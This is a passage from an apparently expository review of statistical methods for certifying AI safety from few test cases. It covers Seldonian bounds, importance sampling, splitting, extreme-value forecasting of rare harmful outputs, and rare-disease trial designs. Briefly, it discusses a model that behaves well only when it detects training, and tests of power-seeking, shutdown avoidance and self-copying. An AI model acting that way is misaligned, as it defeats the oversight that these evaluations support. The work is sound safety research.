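For example, an old chatbot might mention a crisis line in 10% of conversations about suicide, and a new one in 90%. When the old chatbot's logs are used to evaluate the new one, each conversation counts nine times if it contains a mention and a ninth if it doesn't. The weighted average is correct in the long run. But among 20 logged conversations, only about two will contain a mention, and those two carry 90% of the weight. The estimate is about as precise as one from two or three conversations with the new chatbot. In 12% of such samples, none of the 20 conversations will contain a mention, which leaves no evidence about what the new chatbot would usually do. With 20,000 relevant conversations, the same weights would cause little trouble, since about 2,000 would contain a mention.

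The weights also multiply over the steps of a task. A language model produces its answer in small units of text called tokens, and each token is a step. If the new model is 5% more likely to choose each of 200 tokens, the whole answer gets a weight of about 17,000, so a few records can determine the result.

Old records contain no outcomes of actions that the old policy never took, so importance weighting underestimates the performance of a new policy that takes them. This error is safe if the developer needs a lower bound on good outcomes. If the developer applies the weighting to harms instead, the error makes the new policy look safer than it is.

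Developers can evaluate a new version of a language model without importance weights by having it answer old prompts. This samples its answers directly, but it cannot show how the user would have replied to them.

### What twenty cases can show

Several Seldonian algorithms calculate the upper bound with *Hoeffding's inequality*. For *m* independent test cases and a harm score with range *b*,

upper bound = observed average harm + *b*√(ln(1/δ) / 2*m*)

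If the score is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, then *b* is 1. With 20 relevant cases, no failures and 95% confidence, the bound on the failure rate is √(ln 20 / 40), or about 27%. It falls to 1% after ln 20 / (2 × 0.01²), or about 15,000, cases without a failure. The exact zero-failure bound is 14% for the 20 cases and reaches 1% after 299.

Hoeffding's inequality needs more cases than necessary here because it allows for any scores between 0 and 1, including an even split between 0s and 1s, whose average varies the most. Its margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases, so halving the limit takes four times as many cases. When failures are rare, the number of failures varies much less. The exact bound accounts for this, so halving the limit takes only about twice as many cases.

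Researchers often replace Hoeffding's inequality with an approximate method. In the 2015 experiments, a bound without such approximations needed 900 runs to improve the policy on a standard simulated driving task, or 400 with a more careful search. The *bootstrap*, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, needed as few as 50. The observed error rates stayed below 0.6%, within the 5% that Thomas and colleagues allowed.

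These approximations are unreliable when failures are rare. Student's *t*-test, another common choice, adds a margin to the average score that is proportional to the standard deviation of the scores. If none of the 20 cases is a failure, the average and the standard deviation are both zero, so the upper bound is also zero and the candidate passes any limit. The bootstrap has the same defect, because resampling 20 zeros gives only zeros. A version that fails in 10% of relevant cases has a 12% chance of producing no failures in 20 cases, and either method would then put the upper bound on its failure rate at zero. A developer with yes-or-no results should use the exact bound in step 3, which the Seldonian framework permits.

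### Why a limit on average harm misses rare cases

A change that always fails in a situation that arises in 1 in 10,000 conversations raises the overall failure rate by only 0.01 percentage points. A rule that allows an overall failure rate of 1% will usually accept the change if the system works well elsewhere. With a limit of 0.01%, accepting the change would require about 30,000 random conversations without a failure, and only about three of those would involve the rare situation.

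The rare situation therefore needs its own constraint. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Berducci and Grosu, 2022) gives each safety requirement its own yes-or-no cost and threshold, so good results on one requirement cannot make up for bad results on another. However, each threshold applies to an average over all episodes, so failures on a requirement that matters in only a few episodes are still diluted. The constraint has to apply to the conditional failure rate, which the Seldonian framework also allows. In the 2019 work, a user could limit a classifier's error rate within one group, such as women, instead of across everyone.

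A conditional constraint also needs data from the cases it covers, and developers will usually have to find these cases with a detector or write them themselves. The guarantee then depends on the transport assumption that these cases resemble real ones.

Adding constraints does not raise the risk of accepting an unsafe change, because a change that breaks one constraint still has to pass the test for that constraint. But more constraints make good changes harder to approve. A change with an independent 90% chance of passing each of ten tests has a 35% chance of passing them all.

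### The method applied to language models

Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adds a Seldonian test to this process. The algorithm scores answers with a reward model trained on human judgements of helpfulness and a cost model trained on separate judgements of harmfulness. It trains the language model to maximise the reward while keeping a pessimistic estimate of the average cost below a threshold. The estimate adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average, so that the trained model is more likely to pass the final test. For that test, the algorithm scores answers to prompts held out from training and uses a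 *t*-test to calculate an upper bound on the average cost. If the bound is too high, it returns "No Solution Found".

The experiments used three small open models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. With δ set to 10%, Chittepu and colleagues ran the algorithm 30 times on the smallest model, using 1,000 training prompts each time, and it never returned an unsafe model. If the runs had been independent, 30 without an unsafe result would have been just enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 10%. But each run's data were resampled from a common pool, so the runs were not independent. Every candidate also passed the safety test, so the experiment did not show whether the test would reject an unsafe candidate.

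A second experiment compared the method with Safe RLHF, an earlier method without the final test, at five progressively stricter thresholds, with one run at each. Both methods met the three looser thresholds, but only the new one met the two strictest. GPT-4 compared their answers to 100 prompts and judged the new method's less harmful in 46% of cases and more harmful in 29%, with the rest tied. The pessimistic training may explain these gains, since the final test can only accept or reject a model.

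The guarantee has serious gaps for rare situations. The second experiment reserved 4,000 prompts for the safety test. If a situation occurs in 1 in 10,000 prompts, a random sample of 4,000 has a 67% chance of containing no relevant case. Costs can also be negative, so very harmless answers to ordinary prompts can offset a very harmful answer to a rare one. The guarantee is also only as good as the cost model's scores in the target situation, where the model may have had few examples to learn from. Chittepu and colleagues also assume that prompts in use follow the same distribution as those in training, and warn that harmful prompts that were once rare may become common.

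### A guarantee on average

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) limits how far a new policy can depart from one already known to be safe, rather than accepting or rejecting the new policy whole. The method caps the probability of each action at β times its probability under the safe policy, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Raising β moves the result from nearly the safe policy towards the unconstrained new one. The algorithm starts with a low β and raises it for as long as the estimated risk stays within the user's limit. It estimates the risk by importance-weighting data from earlier policies and counting the next case as a failure.

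The guarantee limits the expected loss to at most the chosen limit plus a term that grows with how much β depends on any single data point. The expected loss is an average over both the situations that arise and the data the developer happened to collect. A Seldonian guarantee instead limits the probability that the data lead to an unacceptable version.

Neither guarantee implies the other. A procedure that produces a perfect system nine times in ten, and otherwise one that fails 10% of the time, has an average failure rate of 1%. It meets a 1% limit on average, but one in ten of its systems exceeds that limit, twice as many as a Seldonian rule with δ at 5% would allow. The Seldonian rule doesn't limit how often wrongly accepted versions fail. If 5% of versions were wrongly accepted and always failed, and the rest failed 1% of the time, the average failure rate would be about 6%.

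With equal weights, the average guarantee needs 99 cases without a failure for a 1% limit, compared with 299 for a certificate at 95% confidence. But a system with a 2% failure rate has a 14% chance of getting through 99 cases without a failure. A developer who makes many small, reversible updates may reasonably care about the average, but a certificate for one high-stakes change needs the high-probability guarantee because the claim is about that version.

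The cap offers some protection in situations missing from the data. Apart from the rescaling, an answer that the safe policy gives once in 1,000 times can appear at most β times in 1,000, whatever the situation. This only helps if the safe policy was already safe in that situation, which an overall average does not establish. The published experiments also allowed far more risk than a high-stakes certificate could. One set the risk limit at 20%. In another, a small language model designed sequences resembling biological molecules, and the method worked best with a limit above 60%.

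### Small losses over repeated updates

A rule that works for one update can fail over a series of them. If a rule allows each new version a conditional failure rate up to half a percentage point above the previous one's, ten accepted updates can raise the rate from 1% to 6% without breaking the rule. Medical statisticians call this gradual decline *bio-creep*. In simulations of updates to medical software, *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) found that bio-creep occurred regularly under rules that did not control the error rate. Two rules that controlled it limited bio-creep and still approved most of the beneficial changes. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), notes that this kind of control assumes the data distribution stays the same.

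*TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) compares rules for language-model systems that rewrite their own prompts and deploy each accepted version. The rules require a system's score in each of several task categories to stay within a tolerance of a reference score. If the reference is the current version's score, a category can lose up to the full tolerance at every update. If it is the original version's score, the total loss cannot exceed the tolerance plus twice the estimation error, however many updates follow. A stricter rule uses the best score so far as the reference.

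The simulations had six categories, and edits that helped some of them usually hurt others. When the reference was the current version, at least one category fell more than 20 percentage points below its starting level in 20 to 58% of runs. With either fixed reference, this happened in fewer than 1% of runs. In an experiment with a real language model, a category fell this far in 13 of 30 runs under rules that checked only the average, even though the average rose. In one run, the average rose from 39 to 61% while the score for simple geometry fell from 29 to 8%. All 13 drops had disappeared by the final version, so evaluating only that version would have missed them, but users would have encountered them before then. The runs were too short to show drops accumulating when the reference was the current version.

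A fixed reference does not make up for a lack of data. With 100 test cases in each of six categories and a tolerance of 5 points, a category can lose about 40 points without violating the guarantee from Hamm and Zhang's formula, even for a single decision at 95% confidence. When they made the margin on the average large enough to be certain of an improvement, they accepted only one edit in 18,000 simulated runs with 100 cases per category. The guarantee also covers only the categories the developer measures, so a rare target situation needs its own category.

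The chance of a wrong acceptance also accumulates across updates. The 2015 paper bounded the probability of at least one bad acceptance in *k* updates at 2δ, but *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this to *k*δ. Over 20 updates at 5% each, that bound reaches 100%. Keeping the overall bound at 5% means testing each update at 0.25%, which raises the number of clean cases needed for a 1% limit from 299 to 597. If every update needs fresh cases, the 20 updates require nearly 12,000. The developer can reuse cases if they learn only whether each update passed, but the error bounds then have to be wider.

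### When rejection keeps a bad behaviour in place

Seldonian rules count "No Solution Found" as safe by definition. Thomas and colleagues say that this suits problems where an acceptable existing method can stay in use, and that their formulation may not work where the rule has to return some other decision. But a developer who changes how a model behaves in a crisis usually does so because the existing behaviour is bad.

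If the current model fails in 20% of conversations with people who show signs of psychosis or mania, and a new version fails in 5%, a rule that requires a rate below 1% will almost certainly reject the new version. This avoids a false certification, but at 1.8 million relevant messages a week, keeping the old version exposes users to an extra 270,000 failures every week.

The developer can avoid much of this drawback by deciding separately whether to deploy a new version and whether to certify it. The diabetes experiment required only that low blood sugar be no more common than under the existing treatment. In the example above, only about 60 relevant conversations with each version would give a similar comparison an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the new version fails less often. The developer could then deploy the new version as an improvement without certifying it.

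This answers the objection only when there is enough evidence for the comparison. With five relevant cases, even a large improvement may not show up, and the developer has to choose a version without statistical proof either way. Keeping the old version can also lead to failures, so the choice should depend on how bad that version is known to be, how severe the new version's failures could be, and how quickly the developer could reverse the change. Sometimes a third option, such as passing the conversation to a person, is better than either version.

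As Thomas and colleagues note, an algorithm that rejects every change always satisfies the Seldonian constraint, so a low rate of false certification is not enough to recommend a rule. Developers should also report how often the rule would reject a change that meets the limit.

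## Estimating failures too rare to observe

When ordinary testing produces no failures, the results look the same whether the true rate is one in ten million or zero. After 1,000 tests without a failure, a developer can say only that the rate is probably below 0.3%. To estimate a much lower rate, the developer needs to know more than whether each test passed, such as which inputs are likely to cause a failure, how close each answer came to one, or how probable a harmful answer was when the model didn't give it.

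*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) introduced this problem for language models as *low-probability estimation*. The task is to estimate the probability that a model's output has a given yes-or-no property when the input is drawn at random from a fully specified distribution, and that probability is too small to measure by random sampling.

### Importance sampling

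*Importance sampling* makes risky inputs more common in the test than in real use, then corrects for this with importance weights, like those that Thomas and colleagues applied to records of older policies. If *p*(*x*) is the probability of input *x* in real use and *q*(*x*) its probability in the test, then

failure rate = average over the test inputs of [*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)] × (1 if the model fails on *x*, otherwise 0)

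In the earlier example, 1 in 10,000 messages shows signs of psychosis or mania, and the model fails on 5% of those, or 5 in a million messages overall. A random sample of 1,000 messages has only a 0.5% chance of containing a failure. If the tester instead includes 500 messages that show these signs in the 1,000, the model will fail on about 25. Such messages are then 5,000 times as common in the test as in real use, so each failure counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. The estimated failure rate is 25 ÷ 5,000 ÷ 1,000, or 5 in a million. Random sampling would need about 5 million messages to produce as many failures.

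Wu and Hilton tried importance sampling on three very small language models, with one, two and four layers. They used the model picking one particular token next as a stand-in for a failure. To find how often the models picked each token, they ran them on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each of eight distributions, such as strings of English words or fragments of Python code. They then chose tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

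One of their importance-sampling methods favours individual input tokens that push the model towards the target output. Another takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can find combinations of tokens that have an effect only together. They compared these with a method that records the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally just before choosing an output, and splits each set into two parts. It then recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent, which turns *n* real cases into *n*² artificial ones without searching for failures. Importance sampling gave the most accurate estimates, and recombination also beat ordinary sampling.

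That ranking depended on a correction that a developer could not make in practice. Before scoring the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling's unadjusted estimate was often zero because it found no input that produced the token. Parulekar and Liu (2026) scored the unadjusted estimates in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, and recombination did far better than importance sampling.

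Importance sampling can fail even when the probability is easy to work out. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs its input's SHA-256 hash, a scrambled code of fixed length. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code, but we can calculate the code's probability by treating the output as random.

Calculating the weights also requires the probability of each input in real use. Wu and Hilton could calculate it because they drew each token independently from a known list, but nobody can calculate it for the messages of real users. The weights can instead be applied to the model's answers to a fixed query, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which the model computes anyway (*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, 2026). *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* therefore samples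 answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweights them. If the unsafe version gives a harmful answer once in 100 times and the real model once in a million, each occurrence counts as 1/10,000. This gives a failure rate for one query, which will usually be too low if the real model can fail in ways that the unsafe version rarely does.

### Splitting

*Splitting* reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. It needs a severity score that measures how close each case came to failure. The tester runs 1,000 random cases, keeps the 100 with the highest scores, and makes small random changes to them to produce 900 more, rejecting any change that takes a case below the lowest score kept. A further acceptance rule keeps the cases in the proportions they would have in the original population above that score. The tester then keeps the top 100 of the new set, and so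 on. If five such stages each keep a tenth of the cases, and a tenth of the final set are failures, the estimated failure rate is

(1/10)⁵ × 1/10 = 1 in a million

This takes 5,500 tests. With random sampling, the tester would expect one failure in a million tests.

It is hard to make small changes to text, because replacing one word can change the meaning completely. Parulekar and Liu therefore apply splitting to the model's activations, which vary continuously. They score each point by how far the target token is ahead of or behind the strongest alternative. They use 2,000 points and keep the top 40% at each stage, so reaching a one-in-a-billion event takes about 23 stages. On Wu and Hilton's models and distributions, the method had the following average losses (lower is better).

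| Method | Similar penalties for over- and underestimates: 1, 2 and 4 layers | Heavier penalty for underestimates: 1, 2 and 4 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, token by token | 225, 443, 707 | 83,800, 338,000, 538,000 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 456, 453, 380 | 312,000, 285,000, 279,000 |
| Recombined activations | 67, 54, 47 | 8, 2,017, 857 |
| Splitting on activations | 17, 51, 28 | 670, 20,500, 4,547 |

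Splitting came closest to the true probabilities on the one- and four-layer models and roughly tied with recombination on the two-layer model. Recombination did better when underestimates were penalised more heavily, because it tends to overestimate. It is also 300 to 400 times faster. Recombination could be the better choice for safety claims despite being less accurate, because an overestimate may lead to the rejection of a good system, but an underestimate may lead to the certification of an unsafe one.

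Splitting on activations can still underestimate probabilities by a factor of 1,000 or more. The method starts from real activations but generates new ones from a smooth distribution fitted to a sample of 65,536, and the estimate depends on how quickly that distribution's tails thin out. Parulekar and Liu tested different tails on 12 tokens from the hardest set of inputs. With the tails of a normal distribution, 11 of the 12 estimates were at least 1,000 times too low. With the heavier tails they use by default, one estimate was that far off, and with even heavier tails, none were. The choice made little difference on two other sets of inputs. A developer who didn't know the true probabilities would struggle to tell which tail was right, because the sample contains few extreme activations. Parulekar and Liu say that their method estimates risk and does not formally certify safety.

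The severity score matters just as much. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes an ideal score as the probability that a partly written answer will end in failure. But before the model has written anything, that probability is the number the tester wants to estimate. Learning the score from examples is also hard, because a one-in-a-million failure yields about one example per million runs.

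Practical methods therefore use a rough guide to direct the sampling. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's internal representations to judge which partial answers are most likely to end in the rare event, and shifts more of the sampling towards those. A poor guide can miss failures altogether. For example, a score for how strongly an answer endorses a user's delusion would direct sampling towards answers that endorse it completely, but not towards an answer that gives the wrong emergency number.

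### Splitting from outside the model

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RARETRAP, a method that needs only prompts and responses, so an outside tester can use it on a commercial model. RARETRAP makes each prompt from 200 random numbers, which it converts into 40 tokens using the vocabulary of a second, smaller model. Text is hard to change by small amounts, so the method makes small changes to the numbers instead, which produces related prompts. Eshra and colleagues applied it to answers that run past a length limit, usually 20,000 tokens, and to answers that repeat themselves almost endlessly. The severity of both behaviours is easy to score, using the length of the answer or its degree of repetition.

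For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the top tenth of the first 1,000 answers had at least 878 tokens. The next two stages raised the threshold to 1,719 and then 8,118. Of the final 1,000 answers, 335 reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimate was

(1/10)³ × 335/1,000 = 3.35 in 10,000

This took 3,700 tests. GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning effort, reached the same length in an estimated 1.3% of cases. For ten open-weight models given prompts from a shared distribution, the estimates ranged from 0.13% to 100%.

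Eshra and colleagues compared their estimates with direct sampling in four settings, and in each the average of five runs fell within the 95% confidence interval from direct sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities that these comparisons cover. None of the main experiments reached very rare events. The lowest estimate was 2.3 in 10,000, a rate at which a tester would expect about one failure from 3,700 direct tests. The paper therefore shows that splitting works on commercial models through their public interfaces, but not that it can measure one-in-a-million failures, for which developers would need it most.

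The probabilities are also calculated over very unusual prompts, mostly short strings of characters from different scripts with no clear request. Replacing the small model that supplies the vocabulary changed some estimates by a factor of nearly 60. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the results as reference measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. A certificate for a target situation would need prompts like those of real users, perhaps taken from past conversations.

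### Forecasting from the most dangerous queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) extrapolates from a small set of ordinary queries to a much larger one. It uses each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a single sampled answer shows a given behaviour. Two queries may both get a safe answer when tested once, even if their elicitation probabilities are 1 in 100 and 1 in a billion. A tester can estimate this probability by sampling many answers. For one exact wording of a harmful answer, the tester can instead multiply the probabilities the model assigns to each token, which gives values far too small to find by sampling.

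Much of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger deployment will contain more dangerous queries than the test did. To forecast how dangerous, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* to a score:

score = −ln(−ln *p*)

They then use *extreme-value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in large samples. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many draws tends towards one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores lead to one of these, the *Gumbel* distribution. If so, the share of queries above a high score follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

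ln(share of queries above the score) = *a* × score + *b*

The method fits a line, with parameters *a* and *b*, to the ten highest scores in the test. For a deployment of *n* queries, it extends the line to the score that only 1 in *n* queries exceeds. Converting that score back to a probability gives the forecast for the most dangerous query in the deployment.

As a simplified example, suppose 1 in 100 queries has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and 1 in 1,000 has one of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the score follows a straight line, the exponent shrinks by another third with every further tenfold increase in queries. The forecast elicitation probability of the most dangerous query is then 0.2% in a deployment of 10,000 queries, 1.7% in one of 100,000 and 6.5% in one of a million. If the 1-in-1,000 value had been 3 × 10⁻⁵, the forecast for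 100,000 queries would have been 0.3% instead of 1.7%. A forecast from ten points can therefore change a good deal depending on which queries are in the test.

This method relies on the *smooth-tail assumption*, which is that the pattern among the most dangerous queries tested continues among more dangerous ones not yet tested. Jones and colleagues support the Gumbel shape by analogy to how a language model's errors fall as training increases, and by checking forecasts against larger sets of queries.

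The main tests used generated requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, 100,000 on each of 19 topics. The forecasts used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the results for 10,000 to 90,000, on two Claude models and the base versions of both. The baseline method fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives average errors in powers of ten.

| What they forecast | Line through ten highest scores | Bell curve through all scores |
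|---|---|---|
| Misuse: elicitation probability of the most dangerous query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: share of queries above a danger threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse: chance of at least one harmful output | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: share of system prompts that cause one | 1.05 | 4.10 |

An average log error of 1.7 means that the forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for the baseline. Increasing the number of test queries to 1,000 reduced the average error to a factor of 16 to 29, depending on deployment size. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the forecasts for the most dangerous query were within a factor of ten. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the 1.7 average, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Most of these errors concern tiny probabilities, and the average absolute error was below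 two percentage points.

Forecasts from the line underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. The line is therefore the safer of the two, but a valid 95% upper bound would be too low at most 5% of the time. Jones and colleagues give no uncertainty ranges, so a developer cannot use the forecast as a confidence bound.

These tests mostly measured the probability of one exact answer. In a smaller, more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted how many contained useful harmful content. The average log error was only 0.17, a factor of about 1.5. The last row of the table comes from multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying the model's own weights or other important information elsewhere. For these questions, 100,000 generated system prompts gave the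 model different jobs and personalities.

Forecasting the chance of at least one harmful output matters because small risks add up over many queries. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting a harmful output, the chance of at least one is 63%, even though no single query looks dangerous.

Jones and colleagues tested deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test set, with queries from the same source. An estimated 1.8 million ChatGPT messages a week show signs of psychosis or mania, so a forecast from 1,000 such messages would have to extrapolate 1,800-fold to cover a single week. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) tries to make such forecasts more reliable by changing the agents instead of the forecasting method. It fine-tunes them so that a forecast from a small set of tasks matches the worst risks in a larger set that simulates deployment.

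### Failures with a separate cause

All these methods can miss a failure whose cause is unrelated to the near-failures they observe. Suppose that 1 in 100,000 queries contains an unusual phrase that always makes the model fail, and that the model otherwise behaves as in the forecasting example. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of containing no such phrase. It would then produce the same ten highest scores, and the same forecast of 1.7% for the most dangerous of 100,000 queries, as if the phrase had no effect. But those 100,000 queries have a 63% chance of including at least one with the phrase, which would make the model fail every time. Fitting a better curve would not help, because the scores contain no information about the phrase.

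The same phrase would make the estimate in the importance-sampling example unreliable. If the phrase occurs in 1 in 100,000 ordinary messages, it adds 10 failures per million to the 5 per million from psychosis and mania. The tester has 500 ordinary messages, so there is a 99.5% chance that none of them contains the phrase. The estimate then stays near 5 per million, a third of the true rate. In the other 0.5% of tests, a single failure is weighted so heavily that the estimate is over 100 times too high. The estimates are still correct on average over many repetitions, but almost all of them are too low.

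Splitting would also miss the phrase. A message that differs from it by one word gets a safe answer and a low severity score, so the tester discards it early. Recombining activations helps only if the parts that cause the failure already appear in the sample.

Such a cause need not be an accident. Wu and Hilton discuss a model that looks for clues about whether it is in training or in real use, and behaves well only in training. They suggest estimating its failure rate over a range of inputs broad enough to include everything the model could meet in deployment. This would give the dangerous inputs some probability. But a method that has to find examples could still miss them, which is one reason Wu and Hilton want methods that don't depend on search.

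The zero-failure bound covers failures from any cause. After 1,000 clean tests on randomly chosen queries, it allows for a failure rate of up to 0.3%, which is well above the rate of failures triggered by a phrase that occurs in 1 in 100,000 queries. The other methods can justify lower estimates only by assuming that unseen failures resemble the near-failures in the test, or occur in the kinds of cases the tester chose to examine.

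A high forecast is still useful because it gives the developer a reason to fix the model before release, even if other causes of failure remain hidden. Jones and colleagues also suggest updating forecasts during deployment. A query far above the fitted line could then reveal a separate cause of failure, but only after a real user had sent it.

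## How rare-disease trials work with few patients

A conventional drug trial randomly assigns patients to a new treatment or a control group. Designers of rare-disease trials can use several methods that need fewer patients, but each relies on an assumption that a large conventional trial would not need.

### Getting more information from each patient

In a *crossover trial*, every patient receives both the new drug and the control treatment, in random order. Investigators compare each patient's two results, so lasting differences between patients cancel out. If two measurements on the same patient have a correlation of ρ, the trial needs (1 − ρ)/2 times as many patients as a conventional one. If ρ is 0.8, ten patients give as precise an answer as 100 would in a conventional trial.

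A crossover trial assumes that the disease is stable and that the first treatment has worn off before the second begins. *Study design challenges and strategies in clinical trials for rare diseases* describes this design as unlikely to be feasible for an inherited brain disease, because treatment takes a long time and researchers don't know how long its effects last. Any effect left over from the first treatment would shrink the measured difference between the treatments.

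An *N-of-1 trial* repeats the crossover in a single patient, who switches between drug and placebo several times. If the drug does nothing, the chance that all five comparisons favour it is 1 in 32. A positive result shows only that the drug works for that patient. Applying it to others assumes that they would respond the same way, which further switches in the same patient cannot test.

*Enrichment* means recruiting patients who are likely to show an effect, which helps when informative patients are scarce. Suppose a drug works in a quarter of patients and does nothing for the rest. The average effect is then a quarter as large as it is among responders, so an ordinary trial needs about 16 times as many patients as one that enrols only responders. The enriched trial has to screen four patients on average for each one it enrols, but it still screens only about a quarter as many patients as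 the ordinary trial enrols. This calculation assumes that the screening test identifies responders correctly, and the trial's result applies only to patients like those enrolled.

In a *sequential trial*, investigators analyse the results as they arrive and stop once the answer is clear, which reduces the average number of patients needed. They have to set stricter thresholds in advance, because an ordinary test at the 5% level, repeated at five evenly spaced points, gives a false positive about 14% of the time. They also assume that early patients resemble later ones. Early stopping does little to reduce the number of cases needed to certify an AI system. If a certificate requires 299 cases without a failure, testing can stop at the first failure, which takes about 20 cases on average when the failure rate is 5%. A system that never fails still needs all 299.

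### Control groups from outside the trial

In a *single-arm trial*, every patient receives the new treatment. Investigators compare the results with an *external control*, such as the records of earlier patients or each patient's own condition before treatment. This design can halve the number of patients needed, and nobody with a fatal disease has to take a placebo. Investigators must assume that, without the treatment, the trial's patients would have had the same results as the external control.

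*The Use of External Controls in FDA Regulatory Decision Making* (Jahanshahi, Gregg and colleagues, 2021), a review led by staff of the drug company BioMarin, found 45 such approvals between 2000 and 2019 in selected fields outside cancer. In 44% of them, the control was past patient records, and in 33% it was the patients' own earlier condition. One trial, of a drug for a rare metabolic disorder, had four patients.

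Trials this small can be convincing if the benefit is dramatic. Suppose 5% of untreated infants survive the first year of a disease. If a drug does nothing, the chance that at least four of nine treated infants survive is about 1 in 1,600. Even if the trial happened to recruit healthier infants, 10% of whom would have survived anyway, the chance would still be below 1%. According to *A roadmap to using historical controls in clinical trials* (Ghadessi, Tang and colleagues, 2020), regulators accept external controls only in exceptional situations. The effect has to be dramatic, the usual course of the disease highly predictable and the outcome objective, and investigators have to understand how differences between patients affect that outcome.

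The same few patients provide little evidence about harms. If none of four patients has a particular side effect, the 95% upper bound on its rate is still 53%. A certificate for an AI system is more like a bound on side effects than evidence of a dramatic benefit.

*Externally Controlled Trials* (Zhu, Izem and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways an external control can mislead. *Covariate shift* is a difference in recorded characteristics, such as tumour size, and analysts can adjust for it. *Outcome drift* is the difference in outcomes that remains after the adjustment. A single-arm trial cannot detect this drift because it has no untreated patients of its own. Analysts can only calculate how large a hidden bias would have to be to overturn the conclusion.

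Several common biases favour the new drug. Burger, Gerlinger and colleagues (2021), in *The use of external controls*, note that trial patients often do better than patients in ordinary care, and that care tends to improve over time. Moroz, Wilson and colleagues (2014), in *Comparison of anticipated and actual control group outcomes in randomised trials*, compared the control-group results that planners of childhood cancer trials had expected with the actual results, and concluded that historical comparisons are biased towards the new treatment.

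In 1976, the statistician Stuart Pocock proposed adding historical controls to a smaller randomised control group, which can reveal outcome drift. He set six conditions for using them, which Harton, Segal and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Real-World and Randomized Control Trial Data Using Data-Adaptive Weighting*, quote in full:

1. The historical patients received the same, precisely defined standard treatment as the randomised controls.
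2. They took part in a recent clinical study with the same eligibility requirements.
3. Both studies evaluated treatment in the same way.
4. Important patient characteristics were distributed similarly.
5. The same organisation ran both studies, with largely the same investigators.
6. Nothing else suggests that the results should differ.

Ordinary health records cannot meet all six conditions because they don't come from a clinical study. They may also capture as few as 30% of deaths, according to Harton and colleagues. Hatswell, Freemantle and colleagues (2020) say in *Summarising salient information on historical controls* that historical data in general only occasionally meet the conditions exactly.

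Even very similar trials can give different results. *How to use prior knowledge and still give new data a chance?* (Weber, Hemmings and Koch, 2018) describes two trials of omeprazole for indigestion, Bond and Opera, which the same company ran in different regions with almost identical protocols. In Bond, 42.5% of patients on the higher dose had complete relief, against 26.0% on placebo. In Opera, the figures were 33.7% and 30.5%. If the drug's true effect were the same in both trials, a gap this large between the results would arise by chance only about 4% of the time. Borrowing Bond's placebo group for Opera would have raised the apparent benefit from about 3 percentage points to nearly 8.

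### Extrapolation as regulators define it

Extrapolation uses evidence from a source population to support a conclusion about a target population. The main regulatory framework covers medicines for children and comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together regulators and drug companies. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted it as *E11A Pediatric Extrapolation* (2024). The framework permits extrapolation when one can assume that the course of the disease and the expected response to the medicine are sufficiently similar in both populations.

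Developers judge whether a disease is similar in adults and children by comparing its causes, definition, symptoms and course. Most adult heart failure has different causes from heart failure in children, but one form, dilated cardiomyopathy, is similar in both, so developers can extrapolate within that subgroup. They judge whether the response to treatment is similar by examining how patients respond to the drug and to related drugs, and whether the studies measure that response in the same way. A drug that acts only on a receptor absent in the first six months of life would not work in infants that young, even if it works well in adults. Developers also have to compare how the body absorbs and processes the drug.

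E11A treats similarity as a matter of degree. If the evidence of similarity is strong, a study showing that children reach the same blood levels of the drug as adults may be enough. If large uncertainties remain, the developer may need a randomised trial in children.

Regulators used to consider extrapolating safety generally unacceptable. E11A now allows it, but includes questions about harms specific to the target population. For example, corticosteroids can slow growth in children, which data from adults could not reveal.

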